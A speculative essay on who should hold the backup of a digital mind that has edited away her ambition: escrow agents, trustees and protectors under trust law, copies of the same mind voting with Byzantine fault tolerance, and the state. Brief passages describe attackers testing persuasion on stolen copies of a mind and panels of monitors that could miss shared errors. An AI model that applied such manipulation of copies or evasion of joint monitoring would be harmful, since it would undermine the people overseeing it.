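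Mara was in good health when she signed her agreement and had time to read it, but whoever pays the agent could still influence what happens to her backup. If edited Mara pays, she might let the contract lapse so that the backup is deleted, as she has asked. If her former partner pays, the agent has a reason to interpret the release conditions loosely, in favor of release. An employer who misses her ambition might also pay for that interpretation.

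Existing escrow contracts suggest some protections. SCL advises customers to secure a right to pay the agent's fees themselves, so that the agreement doesn't end because the developer stopped paying. Mara could go further and pay in advance from a fund that her edited self can't withdraw from. She could also give an outsider the right to enforce the agreement. For example, a clause in Law Insider's *Third party escrow agent* requires companies that run internet domain registries to get consent from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, before they choose an agent, and to name ICANN as a beneficiary of the contract.

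Paying in advance would not remove the agent's commercial interests. According to NCC Group's *Annual report and accounts for the year ended 30 September 2025*, its escrow business, Escode, earned £21.0 million from escrow contracts and £12.2 million from verification in the last six months of that year. Such an agent makes money by holding and testing deposits. Restoring Mara would end her storage fees and might start a lawsuit, so an agent in doubt would have a financial reason to leave her in storage.

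The agent may also be sold. NCC Group bought Iron Mountain's escrow business (NCC Group, 2021), leaving its depositors with a custodian they had not chosen. Mara's terms should bind any buyer and provide for a successor if the agent becomes insolvent.

### A release clause for Mara

A lawyer who turned Mara's instruction into an escrow clause might write:

> If the edited mind regrets the edit, or can no longer judge it, the agent shall notify her, allow thirty days for an objection, and then run the backup in her place.

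The agent can't apply the word "regrets" in the clause, because regret is a state of mind and an agent can act only on events. The clause could instead require a signed statement of regret, or two statements a month apart so that one bad week isn't enough, since an agent can check signatures and dates. But this would mostly help minds that could have restored their own backups under self-custody. It wouldn't help a mind whose edit removed whatever would have made it regret the change, because that mind will never sign.

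The drafter could look for outward signs instead. Mara might list events such as leaving her job, losing half her income or abandoning her largest project. These are easy to verify, but she should also expect them if the edit removes her ambition as planned, so the clause would reverse a successful edit as readily as a mistaken one. Signs of unintended damage, such as confusion or an inability to manage her money, would work better, but they would miss a mistaken edit that left her competent and solvent.

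The second condition, that Mara "can no longer judge" the edit, conflicts with the right to object. If she has lost the ability to judge, her objection should count for little, yet under ordinary escrow rules it would block the release. If the agent ignores her objection, it has already decided that she can't judge, which is the point in dispute. A written test probably wouldn't settle this. If Mara recorded ten reasons for keeping her ambition before the edit, and the agent later asked her to explain them, she could probably do it from memory, since explaining why something once mattered doesn't require her to care about it now.

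The release condition could also be a date. On the second anniversary of the edit, the agent could restore only Mara's ambition, assuming engineers can separate it from her other traits. After a month, having recently lived as both versions of herself, she would choose which to keep. The agent would not need a theory of regret, and it could observe her choice. But edited Mara would have to undergo a change she doesn't want, and her restored ambition might make her want to stay ambitious, just as her contentment made her want to stay content, because the quiet life would now look like a waste.

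Some parts of Mara's instruction suit escrow. An agent could restore her after two signed requests a month apart, or after ninety days in which no version of her had run, without judging what is good for her. Her former partner's claim meets neither condition. To act on it, someone would have to decide whether Mara, who is contented and articulate, has lost the ability to judge her edit, and she never gave her escrow agent that discretion.

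## The case for a trustee

Mara's escrow agent cannot rule on whether she has lost the ability to judge her edit, but a trustee could. In a trust, a settlor transfers property to a trustee, who manages it for a beneficiary on terms the settlor usually sets out in a deed. The trustee has legal title to the property but may not use it for personal gain. Some settlors also appoint a separate protector with some power over the trust, such as a veto on the trustee's decisions.

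Trustees must act for the beneficiaries and not for themselves (loyalty), act with care and competence (prudence), and treat beneficiaries fairly when their interests conflict (impartiality). Morley and Sitkoff (2018), in *Making Directed Trusts Work*, cite the general American rule that these duties apply even when a trustee uses a power that the deed expressly grants. A deed can relax some of a trustee's duties, but the New Mexico Legislature's text of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law for American states, lists good faith among the duties that no deed can remove.

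A trustee who hired out the ambitious Mara to an employer would breach the duty of loyalty. One who restored her on her former partner's word, without examining the edited Mara, would breach the duty of prudence. Like an escrow agent, a trustee who charges an annual fee has a financial reason to leave her in storage, but the trustee would be liable for acting on it.

### Events that nobody listed

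Mara could not have listed every event that ought to bring her back. Suppose she stays content but makes eleven more edits in a year, each removing something else she might have missed. Or suppose the only firm maintaining the emulator for her backup is about to close. Neither event is a release condition, so an escrow agent would keep storing the file, and in the second case nobody would eventually be able to run it. A trustee could pay for an examination of the edited Mara, or convert the backup to a new format while the old emulator still worked.

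Section 412 of the Uniform Trust Code, in the Kansas Judicial Council's annotated text, also lets a court change a trust's terms or end the trust if, because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, doing so would further the trust's purposes. Any change must follow the settlor's probable intention as far as practicable. If engineers learned to restore ambition without changing Mara's memories, a court could add that option to a deed that mentioned only full restoration.

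The drawback of discretion is that the trustee's own opinions can affect the outcome. A trustee who admires ambition may see Mara's contentment as a symptom, and some people with legal power over others abuse it. Under trust law, a beneficiary can sue and a court can remove the trustee. This works well enough for money, which a court can order the trustee to repay, but less well if the trustee has already stopped the edited Mara and kept no copy of her.

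### One mind in two roles

The Mara who made the backup is the settlor, and the custodian is the trustee. The beneficiary is much harder to identify. Mara set up the arrangement for her own good, but the edited Mara wants the backup gone and the stored Mara might want to run again. If the two disagree, the trustee can't decide what to do just by being loyal to "Mara".

If the edited Mara is the only beneficiary, replacing her against her will looks like a plain breach of loyalty. If the stored Mara is the only beneficiary, the trustee has no reason to care that the edited Mara likes her life. If both are beneficiaries, the trustee has a duty of impartiality. A trustee of money can satisfy that duty by giving one beneficiary the income and another the capital, but there is no comparable way to divide one life between two Maras, although parallel restoration comes closest.

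A stored mind also fits awkwardly into property law. A court might decide that the backup was a person, whom the trustee could not own, or an ordinary file, which would have no interests for the trustee to protect. Mara's lawyer could avoid this problem by putting the decryption key, the storage contract and a maintenance fund into the trust, much as some cryonics customers leave money in trust for their own revival. The trustee would then control access to the stored Mara without claiming to own her.

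### Whether the edited Mara can end the trust

English law makes it easy for beneficiaries to end a trust. In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a will left East India Company stock in trust for a child and told the trustees to accumulate the income until he was 25. He came of age at 21 and asked for all of it. Lord Langdale held that he need not wait, because the whole gift already belonged to him. *The nature of Saunders v Vautier applications* (Wilde, 2023) sets out the wider rule that courts drew from the case. Beneficiaries who are adults of sound mind and own the whole interest between them can, if they all agree, end the trust and take the property, even if the deed forbids it. A settlor can prevent this by giving the beneficiary less than the whole interest.

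Wilde describes two common justifications. The first, as the lawyer Paul Matthews puts it, is that a gift belongs to the recipient, who may enjoy it or destroy it. The second, from Lord Langdale, is that a beneficiary who has to wait can sell the right to future payment at a discount, so enforcing the delay just costs him money. Langdale's argument does not apply to Mara, since no decent market would let her sell an interest in her stored self. Matthews's argument fits the edited Mara's request for deletion uncomfortably well. But it assumes that the settlor gave the thing away, and the earlier Mara could reply that she gave her later self nothing and put the backup where that self could not reach it.

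A trust's protective purpose may not stop a court from applying the rule. Disinherited's *Collapse of Gift*, a post on a lawyer's blog, describes a British Columbia case about a trust that a court had set up to hold a structured settlement. The Public Trustee objected that the settlement would fail in its aim if the beneficiary could end the trust at 19, but the court applied the rule anyway. Wilde argues, against the usual view, that judges have some discretion to refuse. Judges in Guernsey clearly do, under a statute quoted in 5 Stone Buildings' *Terminating a Trust* (2020).

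American courts took a different approach in *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889). According to LexPlug's *Claflin v. Claflin*, Wilbur Claflin's will gave his son Adelbert $10,000 at 21, $10,000 at 25 and the balance at 30. Adelbert received the first payment and sued for the rest. Massachusetts's highest court made him wait, although the money was otherwise already his. Its reason, as quoted by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (1946), was that "the purposes of the trust have not been accomplished".

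Section 411 of the Uniform Trust Code keeps this rule. Without the settlor's consent, the beneficiaries can end the trust only if they all agree and a court finds that it no longer serves a material purpose. If the settlor also consents, they don't need that finding, because everyone with a possible interest in the trust agrees to end it. This exception removes the protection when the settlor is also the sole beneficiary. The edited Mara could consent in both roles and end the trust, even if it still served her earlier self's purpose.

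The outcome therefore depends on how a court counts Maras:

| Who counts as whom | Under *Saunders v Vautier* | Under section 411 |
|---|---|---|
| One person, who is settlor and sole beneficiary | The edited Mara can end the trust | She can end it by consenting in both roles |
| Two people, with the edited Mara as sole beneficiary | She can end the trust | She must show that no material purpose remains |
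| Two people, both beneficiaries | She also needs the stored Mara's consent, or a court's approval on the stored Mara's behalf | She must show that no material purpose remains, and a court must protect the stored Mara's interests if nobody consents for her |

Some states have altered the section. The Maine Legislature's *Modification or termination of noncharitable irrevocable trust by consent* also requires that ending the trust be in the beneficiaries' best interests, even when the settlor agrees. The Illinois General Assembly's version, which has the same title, makes termination by consent depend on whether the trust still has a material purpose. Either version would give a court some reason to stop the edited Mara from ending the arrangement by herself.

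Making the stored Mara a beneficiary gives her the most protection, if a court will accept a paused mind in that role. The edited Mara could not consent for her, because the Code invalidates consent by a representative who has a conflict of interest. A court could appoint an independent representative for her, or end the trust without her consent if it could protect her interests adequately, but it is hard to see how an order to delete her would protect them.

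Mara should also write down her purpose. The Code never defines "material purpose", an omission that the New Hampshire Bar News' *Probate Litigation* (2011) criticized, and the official comment says courts should not readily infer one. One example the comment gives is a settlor's concern about a beneficiary's judgment, which is close to Mara's worry. The edited Mara could still argue that the trust fails the Code's requirement that a trust be for its beneficiaries' benefit, because its only use is to take away a life she likes.

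### Trusts that people make for themselves

Mara's trust is self-settled, meaning that the settlor is also a beneficiary. Many jurisdictions disfavor self-settled trusts that protect assets from the settlor's creditors, because a debtor could keep enjoying money that his creditors cannot reach. Under the traditional American rule, as the American Bar Association describes it, creditors could reach property in such a trust even if the settlor did not intend to cheat them.

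Offshore jurisdictions such as the Cook Islands offered more protection and drew business away from American banks and lawyers, who lobbied their own states to compete. Alaska changed its law to allow domestic asset protection trusts (DAPTs) in 1997, and Delaware followed the same year. The ranking *Best Situs for DAPTs in 2025* counts 21 states that allow them, while Alper Law's *Domestic Asset Protection Trusts* counts 20. Arkansas joined them in 2023 but requires the trust to be irrevocable and connected to the state (Hurst, Smith and Moore, 2026, in *Private Wealth 2026*). Texas considered a similar law in 2025, but Clark and McIver (2026), in the same volume, report that the bill failed after opponents raised its effect on child support and its conflict with the state's marital property rules.

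A backup could help a mind escape its obligations in a way that money cannot. The mind could put a copy of itself in trust, borrow heavily or commit a crime, and then have the trustee replace it with the copy, which remembers none of this and denies owing anything. Courts would have good reason to distrust a trust that allowed this. Mara's deed should make any restored Mara responsible for the edited Mara's debts and promises.

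Setting up the trust in a state with an asset protection statute may not keep the backup from the edited Mara's creditors. Alper Law, which sells asset protection planning, warns that creditors sue where the debtor lives and that a court in a state without such a statute will probably apply its own law. The court would first have to decide where a digital mind lives.

### Protectors and their duties

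A deed could leave the question of Mara's judgment to a protector. The Uniform Directed Trust Act, a 2017 model law, covers protectors as "trust directors". Morley and Sitkoff, who helped draft it, list powers that a deed may give a director, including to veto a trustee's action, to amend or end the trust, and to decide whether an event has happened or whether a settlor or beneficiary has capacity. A trustee might be glad to leave the decision about capacity to someone who knew Mara.

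State laws differ on whether a protector owes anyone a duty. Morley and Sitkoff report that South Dakota does not treat protectors as fiduciaries unless the deed makes them so. Delaware presumes that they are fiduciaries but allows the deed to override this, and in 2017 a Delaware court dismissed a complaint against a trust director because the deed had done so. Virginia requires protectors to act in good faith with regard to the trust's purposes and the beneficiaries' interests, whatever the deed provides. A speaker in the ACTEC Foundation's *Directed Trusts Laws and Related Uniformed Acts* asks from whom a beneficiary can seek redress if the protector owes no duty and the trustee is not liable for following the protector's orders.

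The 2017 Act gives a protector the same duties as a trustee in a similar position. Utah Code's *Duty and liability of trust director* (2025) enacts a version of that rule. A trustee who carries out the protector's directions has to avoid only "willful misconduct", and neither has to monitor the other. This puts responsibility on the person who made the decision, which is sensible for investments. But it could let a trustee replace Mara on a careless protector's word without checking the evidence. Her deed should require the trustee to examine the evidence independently before any replacement.

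The Act also does not cover the power to appoint or remove trustees. A protector with no authority to order a restoration could keep dismissing trustees until one agreed to it, and other law would determine whether that breached a duty. Mara could prevent this by allowing dismissal only for stated reasons, such as dishonesty or failing to keep the backup readable.

The edited Mara would still have these duties if she were her own protector. Under the Act, a beneficiary who holds a power owes no duty to anyone if it affects only her own interest, but she does owe one if it affects another beneficiary's. If the stored Mara counts as a beneficiary, the edited Mara would have to use a veto over restoration as a fiduciary for the mind she wants to keep switched off.

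### Requests made under duress

Offshore trusts often contain a duress clause, which requires the trustee to ignore instructions from the settlor, the person who created the trust, when the settlor is being coerced. *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (1999), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, shows how such a clause works and how it can fail. Denyse and Michael Anderson ran a telemarketing company that sold shares in the profits from products advertised on late-night television. The scheme promised a return of 50% in 60 to 90 days and paid early investors with later investors' money. The company may have raised at least $13 million and kept an estimated $6.3 million in commissions.

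The Andersons had set up a Cook Islands trust in 1995, with themselves and a local company, AsiaCiti, as trustees. Its deed defined an "event of duress" to include any order by a court anywhere in the world that the protector thought might restrict the trustees' control of the property. Any trustee living where such an event occurred would automatically lose office, and title would pass to a trustee elsewhere.

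In April 1998 a Nevada court ordered the Andersons to bring their money back to the United States. They faxed AsiaCiti, asking it to return the money and account for it. AsiaCiti declared the order an event of duress, removed the Andersons as trustees and refused both requests. The Andersons then told the court they could not comply. The judge did not believe them and had them jailed for contempt in June. In December he ordered their release but found them still in contempt.

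The appeals court upheld the contempt finding because the Andersons were also the trust's protectors. Under the deed, a protector's written certificate settled whether an event of duress had occurred, so they could have certified that there was none and had the money returned. They tried to resign as protectors after the government pointed this out, and the court took that as evidence that they knew how much control they had. They had also drawn more than $1 million from the trust to pay taxes. The court did not decide whether people who deliberately make themselves unable to obey an order can use impossibility as a defence. Alper Law's *FTC v. Affordable Media Case Analysis* reports that a separate lawsuit against the trustee ended in 2002 with a payment of $1.2 million.

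Mara could use a similar clause against an extortionist who wants her ambitious self back and threatens her until she asks for restoration. The trustee would treat her request as void. But if she could override the clause by certifying that she was acting freely, the extortionist would demand that too. The clause protects the backup only if Mara cannot waive it, which also means that she cannot save herself by giving in.

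An extortionist will threaten her only if it seems worthwhile. If $p$ is the chance, in the extortionist's estimate, that a threat will work, $G$ is the gain from success and $C$ is the cost of making the threat, it is worthwhile when

$$pG > C$$

The extortionist, who would gain 100 from an attempt that costs 5, will give up only if they put the chance of success below 5%. Even a duress clause that cannot fail will not protect Mara from someone who thinks she has a secret way around it. The Andersons spent about six months in jail because a judge thought they could still get the money. Mara should therefore publish the clause and avoid any exception that might make people doubt it.

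A duress clause meant to stop extortionists may also obstruct the courts. The Andersons' deed treated a judge trying to recover money for fraud victims as a source of duress, and its wording would have covered almost any judge. If Mara's deed copied it, a court order meant to rescue her from a dishonest trustee could cause her key to be transferred to another trustee abroad, who might refuse to tell anyone where it was. Her clause should cover threats and unlawful force, but not orders from a named court that gave her a hearing.

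Digital minds also face a danger that people with offshore trusts did not. Someone with access to the edited Mara could change her motives again, so that she sincerely asked for the restoration. A trustee looking for signs of duress, such as fear or reluctance, would find none. The trustee could compare her with a record of her state just after the authorised edit, and refuse to act on any request that followed an unexplained change. But if an attacker altered her gradually, through experience and persuasion, the changes might look like the effects of ordinary life.

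### A deed for Mara

A deed that dealt with these problems might read:

> This trust is irrevocable. Its material purpose is to protect me from a change of motive that I would be unable to regret. The trustee holds the key to my backup, the storage contract and a fund for their upkeep. My stored self and my running self are both beneficiaries, and neither may consent for the other. The trustee may have my running self examined, convert the backup to new formats, restore a single motive, or run the backup beside my running self. The trustee may replace my running self only after examining the evidence independently, obtaining the protector's written consent and saving a copy of that self. The protector owes the same duties as the trustee, and may dismiss the trustee only for dishonesty or neglect. My running self may not appoint, dismiss or direct the trustee or the protector, or certify that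 she is free from duress. The trustee must ignore any request made under threat or after an unexplained change of motive. Neither the trustee nor the protector may accept payment from anyone who would gain from a restoration or a refusal. Any restored self takes on the debts and promises of the self she replaces. The trust ends ten years after the edit, when the trustee must give the key to my running self.

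The fourth clause makes a wrongful replacement partly reversible, but it creates a second backup that someone has to keep. The tenth clause limits how long the edited Mara has to live with the threat of reversal. Adelbert Claflin had to wait until he was 30, and a trust over a mind also needs an end date, after which the earlier self's worries no longer count. Ten years is a guess, and Mara would do better to measure the period in subjective time.

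This deed would have given Mara's trustee a way to answer both requests. The edited Mara has asked for deletion after two years, while the purpose her earlier self wrote down still applies. The trustee would therefore refuse and tell her when the trust ends. The trustee could also pay for an examination of whether she had lost more than her ambition. If it found nothing else wrong, her contentment alone would not justify replacing her. Her former partner could give evidence to the examiner but, as neither settlor nor beneficiary, could not compel the trustee to act.

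## The case for copies of the same mind holding each other's backups

A trustee who examines the edited Mara has to learn from records and interviews who she used to be, but another copy of Mara would already know. If she had copied herself before the edit and only one copy gave up her ambition, the others would still have that ambition and would share her memories up to the day they split. As members of one copy-clan, they could keep each other's backups and decide together when to restore one.

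Hanson and Carl Shulman have described how clans of copies of the same mind might behave, but neither has described what they would do with a backup made before an edit.

### Why a copy might make a good custodian

Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins. He predicts that a clan will act as one unit in finance, politics and wage bargaining, and will share liability for what its members do. Shared liability would help a mind whose custodian had wronged her, because she could bring a claim against the whole clan. Hanson also thinks the em economy will favor personalities that are good at governing copies of themselves.

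Copies have a financial reason to guard each other's files. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a set of copies may earn their living from skills they all share, and that pirating just one of them could destroy that income. A storage firm would have less at stake, because the same theft would lose it only a customer.

Copies may also care about each other. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teleportation, which destroys the original body and builds an identical one elsewhere. That view concerns a person's own successor and doesn't show that two successors would care about each other. To argue that they might, Shulman imagines that A, who cares only about her own future selves, is about to split into B and C. She cares equally about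 both, so her wishes are best served if B and C care equally about each other. This gives her a selfish reason to strengthen that concern before she splits.

The unedited Maras also have evidence that other custodians lack, because their lives show roughly what would have happened to the edited Mara if she had kept her ambition. Her edit looks wise if most of them are exhausted and friendless after two years, and worse if they are thriving while she drifts. They can also give an ambitious Mara's view of the edit, so nobody has to wake the stored Mara to get it. The comparison is imperfect because luck will also have made their lives differ, and the Mara who chose the edit may already have been the unhappiest of them.

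### Five Maras

Five running copies of a mind called Mara could agree to keep each other's backups. Before one of them edits out her ambition, the others back her up and test the backup by restarting her from it. Each of the five stores an encrypted copy, so they can replace any copy that decays. A threshold scheme divides the key among them so that any three can use it together. The edited Mara keeps her share of the key to her own backup and to the others' backups.

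Two years later, her former partner asks for her restoration. The five talk, compare their lives and vote. The edited Mara has one vote, so she needs two of her sisters' votes to block the request. Each sister knows that the same group may later vote on an edit of her own, which gives her a reason not to overrule a copy who is content on weak evidence.

Reciprocity works best if all five expect to edit themselves. A Mara who is proud of her ambition and never plans to change has little to fear from a harsh precedent. She may still want the others to hold her backup in case of an accident, but restoring her after one would not require them to assess her judgment.

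### Whether five copies make five judgments

Suppose the edit was a mistake, and each of the five has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing to reverse it. Under the loosest possible rule, any one of them could order a restoration, so the clan would fail only if all five refused. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001,$$

or 0.001%. But if one shared disposition drives all five decisions, such as a dislike of interfering, then they all refuse whenever one does, and the chance is 10%. Even this independent figure is too kind to the clan, because a Mara whose edit removed her wish to go back will almost certainly refuse. With only four real chances to catch the mistake, the figure rises to 0.01%.

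A small amount of shared error destroys most of the benefit. Let $s$ be the chance that a common disposition decides the case for everyone, and suppose that the five otherwise err independently. The chance that all refuse is then

$$P = 0.1s + 0.1^5(1-s).$$

If $s$ is 1%, $P$ is about 0.1%, a hundred times the independent figure. Requiring three votes out of five doesn't solve the problem, because the clan still wrongly refuses 10% of the time if all five share their errors, compared with 0.86% if errors are independent.

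Bostrom and Shulman warn that an attacker could experiment on exact copies of a mind to find its psychological weaknesses, and develop an attack that could work on "an entire copy clan". Someone who stole a copy of Mara could try a thousand versions of a plea for restoration on her, then send the most persuasive one to all five copies.

Even without an attacker, people who work separately can make the same mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the idea that several programs written by different people can protect against each other's faults. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer, which works well if the versions rarely fail together. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.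 Each version had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on a million more cases and compared their answers with a trusted program's.

The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests if failures were independent. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. Some programmers had made the same subtle mistakes. Four, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounded its numbers. Programmers at both universities made the common mistakes, so the mistakes did not come from a single classroom.

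Some supporters of multi-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson's original conclusion covered only one small program, and they allowed that multiple versions might still be worth having, though less reliable than they would be if they failed independently. The five Maras are less independent than the students, who at least had different educations.

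A clan could not easily check that it had avoided this problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. The Maras' target is probably less demanding, but to be 95% confident that all five wrongly refuse together no more than once in 100,000 disputed edits, they would need to see about 300,000 disputed edits without such a failure. No clan is likely to have that many.

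### What language models suggest

Language models offer more recent evidence about software that people can copy and modify. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to another 14,042. When two models in the larger group were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the smaller group, the rates were 60% and 33%.

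In the larger group, pairs of models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed on more of their errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two of Meta's models, one apparently a version of the other adapted to handle images, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. That pair is perhaps the closest match to an edited Mara and her sister. If the comparison holds, removing one motive may leave most of their shared blind spots in place.

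Copies might also favor a mind that thinks as they do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight language models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. To separate favoritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the effect slightly, so the models were probably responding to something in the answers themselves. An unedited Mara might find the stored Mara's reasons more convincing because they resemble her own.

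Other studies make this less certain. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant favoritism in three families of models after adjusting for human ratings and the views of judges outside each family. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of nearly equal quality from 20 models, and treated the bias as something that can lead a model to favor or disfavor its own work. Having judges assess each aspect of an answer separately reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The Maras could likewise vote separately on whether their sister is competent, whether she is happy and whether she understands what she gave up.

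None of these experiments asked a model to judge another mind's life, but they give the clan a reason to measure its members' agreement before relying on it. The clan could, for instance, give all five members the same invented cases and count how often they make the same mistake.

### Reaching one decision when a copy lies

Copies who hold each other's backups also need to act on the same decision. If two Maras think the clan voted to restore a backup and two others think the clan voted to delete it, one pair could restore the backup while the other deletes it. A compromised copy could cause this by reporting different results to different sisters.

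Computer scientists call this the Byzantine agreement problem. In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that if participants cannot sign their messages, tolerating $f$ faulty participants requires a total of

$$n \geq 3f + 1.$$

Three copies can't reliably agree on whether to restore a backup if one of them may lie. Suppose Ann tells Beth "restore" and tells Cora "refuse". When Beth and Cora compare notes, Cora reports that Ann said "refuse". Beth can't tell whether Ann gave them different answers or Cora is lying, because Beth would receive the same messages either way.

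A fourth participant, Dee, breaks the tie. Ann sends her vote to the other three, they tell each other what they heard, and each takes the majority of the three reports. If Ann is the liar, the others have the same three reports and reach the same result. If Cora is the liar, Beth and Dee each have two accurate reports of Ann's vote, which outweigh Cora's false one. Five Maras can therefore tolerate one faulty copy, but tolerating two would take seven.

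The proof assumes that messages arrive within a known time and that recipients know who sent them. If nobody can forge signatures, the honest participants can agree despite any number of faulty ones, as long as messages still arrive on time. Beth could ask Cora to show her Ann's signed vote. But each Mara would have to replace her signing key after every deposit, because the backup may contain the old key.

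The bound also assumes a limit on how many participants are faulty, and an attack that works on every Mara exceeds that limit at once. The method guarantees only that honest participants will agree, not that they will be right. If four honest Maras share a mistaken view of their sister, the method will help them all act on it.

### When the clan wants her back

The unedited Maras may want the edited one restored for their own benefit. Suppose the five pool their income and share it equally. Each used to earn 100, but the edited Mara now earns 60, which cuts everyone's share from 100 to 92. Restoring her ambition would give each of her sisters another 8, whether or not it was good for her. They also share a reputation. Hanson expects the leading clans to be known by a single name and to advertise their members' common qualities, including drive, so an employer who meets the relaxed Mara may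 doubt that the others are driven.

Hanson predicts that clans will discourage arguments among their members to preserve unity. That makes a clan pleasant to belong to, but it could silence the one sister who thinks the edited Mara should be left alone. He expects clan nepotism to cause more trouble than family nepotism does today, and thinks ems will need strong policies against it.

Shulman describes superorganisms, groups of emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Members could agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies of the same saved state, "preventing ideological drift". Such a group would treat the backup as the approved version of the mind and routinely restore members from it when they changed. Shulman argues that these groups could be far more productive than emulations who want to preserve themselves, so competition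 might spread the practice even among minds who would not have chosen it.

Members of a superorganism accept their own replacement, while the edited Mara objects to hers. She was willing earlier to keep backups with her sisters, but that doesn't show she had joined anything like a superorganism. If she had agreed to join one, her sisters could cite that agreement, and she would have to argue that the edit released her from it.

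The edited Mara could also put pressure on her sisters. Bostrom and Shulman list friends and family among the sources of pressure to change one's motives. If Mara persuaded two sisters to give up their ambition too, the three of them could block any restoration. If the edit were a self-protecting mistake, these friendly conversations would have removed the clan's safeguard against it.

### Older copies and outsiders

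One remedy is to give votes to Maras saved at different times. An attack designed for the latest version might fail on one saved ten years earlier, and the earlier Mara would not have any bad habits the clan had picked up since. But she also wouldn't know what had made the ambition painful, and Maras saved at different times may still share a bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that one model tended to favor its own successors.

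Running copies will also grow apart by themselves. Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly. Copies that lead separate lives may judge each other more independently, but they will also know each other less well, which weakens the clan's main advantage.

Outsiders are more independent from the start, though less than their number suggests. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how differently 38 models produce text by measuring how well their answers compressed together. They also counted how often pairs of models made the same mistakes on ten unrelated sets of tests. The most different pairs still failed together more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs (0.086 compared with 0.167, on a scale where 0 is the level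 expected by chance). The study did not test whether choosing different models makes a panel more accurate.

A panel can also outvote its best judge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Outsiders who all mistake Mara's quietness for damage could likewise overrule the one sister who recognises it as contentment.

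Shulman proposes using joint monitoring teams to enforce treaties between rival superorganisms. Each team would include copies from both sides, and every member would have an independent way to alert the outside world if the others cheated. A joint panel of Mara's sisters and the outsiders could watch over her backup in the same way, so that neither group could run it in secret.

The Byzantine bound gives a rough guide to how many seats her sisters should have. If three Maras sit on the panel and one flaw could affect them all, $f$ is at least 3 and the panel needs ten members, seven of them outsiders. With one Mara, it needs only three outsiders. The panel would lose little knowledge by limiting the sisters to one seat, since the others can still give evidence. The edited Mara should have a say in which sister takes the seat, because a clan that wants her back has good reason to send the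 sister who wants that most.

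## The case for the state as custodian, and the risk of coerced reversion

A mind with no copies of its own, no secure machine and no money for a trustee might still want a backup before it edits itself. The state could keep one for it, paid for by taxes, under a court's supervision.

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel asks whether backup storage should be a public service, subsidised for less wealthy AI persons. His character Shriya pays for an expensive backup every year. In one variation she cannot afford any for ten years, so after her accident she is restored aged 25 instead of 35. Free public storage would also spare a poor mind from relying on an employer who pays for the backup and expects influence in return. A grant that the mind could spend on any custodian would have the same benefits, so poverty is a better argument for public funding than for public custody.

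The state's legal powers give it a stronger claim. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone could imprison, copy or mistreat a digital mind inside a private computer without anyone outside noticing. They suggest an equivalent of child protective services, and think society will need to govern what happens on any hardware that can run such minds. Mara could sue if her escrow agent secretly ran her ambitious copy as an unpaid worker, but she would have no way of finding out. An inspector with a legal right to search the agent's machines might find the copy.

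Such inspections would threaten everyone else's privacy. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to the machine, report whether a crime is taking place, and then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be open so that both sides could check how it works. The protection depends on who decides what the inspector looks for, since an inspector that can look for enslaved copies could as easily be told to look for a particular journalist's backup.

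A public custodian should also be easier to hold to account. Auditors can examine its books, courts can review its decisions and legislators can question its director. A private trustee answers mainly to the beneficiaries, and one of Mara's beneficiaries is switched off and so can't question the trustee's decisions.

### The record of public guardians and trustees

Governments already do similar work for people. Public guardians make personal decisions for adults whom a court has found incapable and who have no suitable relative or friend, and public trustees manage these adults' money.

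A national study led by the gerontologist Pamela Teaster recommended one worker for every 20 people, but many American programs have assigned each worker far more. In a 40-hour week, a worker has two hours for each of 20 people but only half an hour for each of 80, including paperwork. Nobody could assess what Mara lost in her edit on half an hour a week, and an overworked agency would probably leave every backup in storage or approve whatever petitioners asked for. Digital caseworkers could copy themselves to meet demand if the agency could pay for the hardware, but the copies would share the original's blind spots.

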